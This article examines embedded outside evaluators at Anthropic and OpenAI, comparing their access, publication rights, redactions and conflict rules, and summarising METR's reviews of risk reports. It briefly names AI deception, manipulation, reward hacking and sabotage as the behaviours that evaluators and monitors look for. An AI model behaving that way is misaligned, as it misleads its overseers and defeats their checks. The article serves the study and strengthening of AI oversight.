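- **Goodfire**, which makes tools for examining the inside of AI models, will help monitor and debug training.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. METR also expects to test OpenAI's monitoring.
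- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research laboratory, will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended.

### How the two companies' terms compare

The companies' published terms differ most on access. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that METR's staff at Anthropic can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk assessment team, and that they have company hardware and a place to work. Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access at OpenAI is not comparable to an employee's.

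| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like access for six METR staff | Selected models, records and employees, depending on the assessment |
| Payment | Evaluators should not depend on the company financially | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace |
| Equity | Evaluators should own none in the company they evaluate | Rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods |
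| Scope | METR's assessments of risk across the company's models and practices | A particular topic for each organisation |
| Publication | No veto over METR's conclusions, but Anthropic can redact non-public information | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |

Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on the developer operationally. That standard is hard to meet when METR's team uses Anthropic's equipment and needs its permission to stay. Taking no payment removes one reason to be lenient, but the team could still be lenient for fear of losing access.

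Evaluators also have their own rules. Apollo Research bars staff with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluating it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for disclosing conflicts and settling disputes. OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team, and can check them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are legitimate reasons to reject someone, but a company could use the same checks to keep out a tough evaluator.

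Transluce's terms have some advantages. Transluce will report what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can take disagreements with OpenAI to the company's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings.

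The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious weakness because the main argument for embedding evaluators is that danger can arise before release. Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model. If its most worrying result concerns that model, the public will not learn of it, although the committee will.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo's agreement lets it publish what its staff learn from OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it in another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The confirmation rule protects OpenAI from an employee's mistake or a misunderstood remark. It also lets OpenAI delay an accurate but embarrassing statement for which Apollo has no other evidence.

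### Whether OpenAI has kept its promise

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, welcomes the agreements but concludes that they do not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners and valuable investigations. But in its announcement, it presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and does not mention the promise of 12 September. Mowshowitz reads this as a sign that the company is retreating from that promise.

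Mowshowitz also doubts that Goodfire's part is an outside evaluation. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which to Mowshowitz looks much like contract work. According to reports, OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire refused. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a company that helps a developer improve its training should not also certify the result.

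Other researchers objected to the limits on talking to staff. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. She said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Even Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list, which could discourage the employees who most need to speak privately.

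OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access. OpenAI's reply is a fair defence of a cautious pilot, but it does not explain why Altman promised employee-like access before the company had decided whether it could provide it.

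By early October, before the agreements, OpenAI had fired three safety researchers. They were accused of sharing information with METR, which they denied. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. After the November announcement, Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" and said OpenAI wanted to abandon it quietly.

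Korbak, who was dismissed, is not a neutral witness, and outsiders have no good way to judge the accusation. Whoever is right, other employees may now hesitate to talk openly to evaluators. A company that wants candid interviews could reduce this fear by stating in writing what staff may tell evaluators and promising not to punish anyone who stays within those limits.

### Why the companies want confidentiality

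Anthropic says it does not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious people and some, such as details of its computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators accept much of this. METR called it "very reasonable" for a developer to check that a report does not accidentally reveal sensitive intellectual property.

Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March attackers stole a key for using public AI models and ran up a large bill in credits. In May others probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an opening METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, and it increased its spending on security. These incidents help explain why developers prefer evaluators to work on company machines, but they don't justify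 refusing evaluators access.

Confidentiality can also protect the evaluator. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out that evaluators need to keep some test questions secret from developers. This may be difficult for an evaluator who works entirely on the developer's computers.

Secrecy causes the most trouble when the same fact is both a trade secret and evidence of danger. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

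That reason is partly about safety: if AI that speeds up AI research is dangerous, publishing instructions for achieving it could spread the danger. But readers were left with a judgment they could not check. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert could disagree about the same evidence.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra gives three benefits. Competing developers could copy safety methods that work. Scientists outside the industry, who stand to gain less from rapid progress, could help set standards. The public could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one.

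This leads to a disagreement about what evaluators should do. OpenAI asks outsiders to examine "safety cases", structured arguments that the company is managing a risk adequately. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, explains that these contain specific, testable claims, along with their assumptions and limits. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's safety claims. Cotra thinks companies' current claims are too vague and incomplete for this, and would rather have evaluators look for new evidence about the most important risks.

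Apollo's approach gives a clearer answer and makes it easier to hold a company to what it said. But a developer can leave out the most awkward claim, much as the sponsor of a medical trial can choose a convenient question. Evaluators should therefore check the developer's claims and have the time and access to pursue their own questions. METR's agreement with OpenAI partly allows this. OpenAI has chosen the training run, but METR will decide what to look for within it.

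### What outside evaluators have found

Since 2025, METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the company's argument that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Anthropic gave METR both the full and the redacted drafts, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public.

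In March 2026 METR (2026) mostly supported Anthropic, finding that the company's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 generally presented the evidence clearly. METR's next review was more critical. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's February claim that there was very little catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development. METR also found flaws in a survey of Anthropic's staff. METR (2026) then published an updated review that anticipated changes to Anthropic's public report, so the criticism appears to have had some effect.

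Anthropic reported in its public August risk report that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not doubled its pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the confidential version was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below a factor of two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it still considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the confidential version that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

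Anthropic's public statement could be literally true and still give readers the wrong impression. At 1.97 times the normal speed, a year's research would take about 6.1 months, compared with 6 months at exactly twice the speed. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Such a threshold is supposed to trigger action before the danger becomes severe, so disagreement about whether a model has reached it matters even when both sides think the present risk is low.

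For its May 2026 Frontier Risk Report, METR asked about company practices as well as models. OpenAI updated its answers to some of the pilot report's questions when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol the next month. A questionnaire can cover monitoring and internal use, which a test of the model would miss, but it works only if the company answers honestly or the evaluator can check the answers.

In most of these cases, METR found no facts that the developer lacked. The 1.97 came from Anthropic's own figures, and OpenAI told METR about incidents involving GPT-5.6 Sol. METR mainly contributed a less favourable reading of evidence the company already had. An outside reading is valuable because the company has an interest in how people interpret the evidence, but these cases give little support to the idea that outsiders usually discover dangers that developers have overlooked. Embedded evaluators with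 better access to records may do so more often.

The developers' formal power over publication shrank as these reviews continued. In June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, although METR said it made no changes it considered problematic. METR warned that the public should not treat its evaluation as robust formal oversight.

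Anthropic still had a veto over a review published on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said that the company made no redactions and that they had changed none of their own conclusions. By 5 November, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could tell readers when it had done so.

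Yet the October review was published in full, while the November assessment was published without most of its best evidence. The October reviewers had worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, but METR's November team had seen much more private information. As evaluators get deeper access, more of what they learn will be confidential, so readers may see less evidence even if evaluators have a stronger right to publish.

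### Safeguards and what they cost

One inexpensive safeguard is to publish the conditions an evaluator worked under. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, and Transluce will use it to document its terms at OpenAI. Readers could then compare evaluations more easily. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain its conditions and limits "meta-transparency" and describes that right as an essential part of Apollo's agreement. But disclosure can only warn readers about a bad arrangement, not fix it, and companies can still refuse access.

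An evaluator's editorial control is harder to protect. OpenAI has agreed not to ask Apollo to remove something merely because it is unfavourable, but someone still has to decide whether a disputed passage reveals a trade secret or is just embarrassing. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can hear Transluce's complaints, but it belongs to the organisation that controls OpenAI. A reviewer chosen by a public body would be more independent, but would add some delay and mean that one more person knows the secret.

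OpenAI's principles also give developers time to fix a problem before an evaluator publishes it. This is sensible when the details would help an attacker. But leading companies release a new model about every two months, so after a 90-day delay the company would often have already replaced the model in the report. The evaluator could publish its overall conclusion promptly and withhold only the dangerous details until the company has fixed the problem.

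Rotating evaluators also has a cost, because each new team has to learn how the company works. If learning takes u weeks and a team stays for T weeks, the share of its time spent learning is:

u / T

If a team needs two weeks to learn the systems, it spends a third of a six-week assessment learning them, about 12% of a four-month one and 2% of a two-year one. Pilots as short as Transluce's are therefore an inefficient model for permanent oversight. A company could keep each team for a year or two and replace its members at different times, so that someone who knows the systems is always there.

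Barring evaluators from working at two companies at once would reduce the risk of leaks, but it would also weaken one of Apollo's main arguments for outside evaluation, that specialists can apply what they learn at one developer to the next. METR, which now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, would need separate teams if the ban applied to individuals. If it applied to whole organisations, METR would have to stop working with one company, and the public would lose the chance to have one organisation assess both.

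Cooling-off periods, which make people wait before moving between a developer and its evaluator, reduce the temptation to please a future employer and the awkwardness of judging former colleagues. But in a small field, they can rule out many qualified evaluators. Suppose 60 people are qualified to evaluate a company's training runs, and 15 of them left that company within the past two years. A two-year wait would exclude a quarter of the 60, probably including those who know the company's systems best. The excluded experts could still evaluate other developers, or answer the evaluation team's questions without taking part in its judgments.

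These safeguards all depend on the developer continuing to cooperate. Anthropic could end METR's access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant each further request from Transluce. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor, but evaluators will still need the developer's permission to investigate anything outside that audit. A law could instead guarantee qualified evaluators a minimum level of access and require a developer to explain its reasons to a regulator before withdrawing access. The developer would lose some control over its secrets, and the government would have to decide who is qualified to see them.
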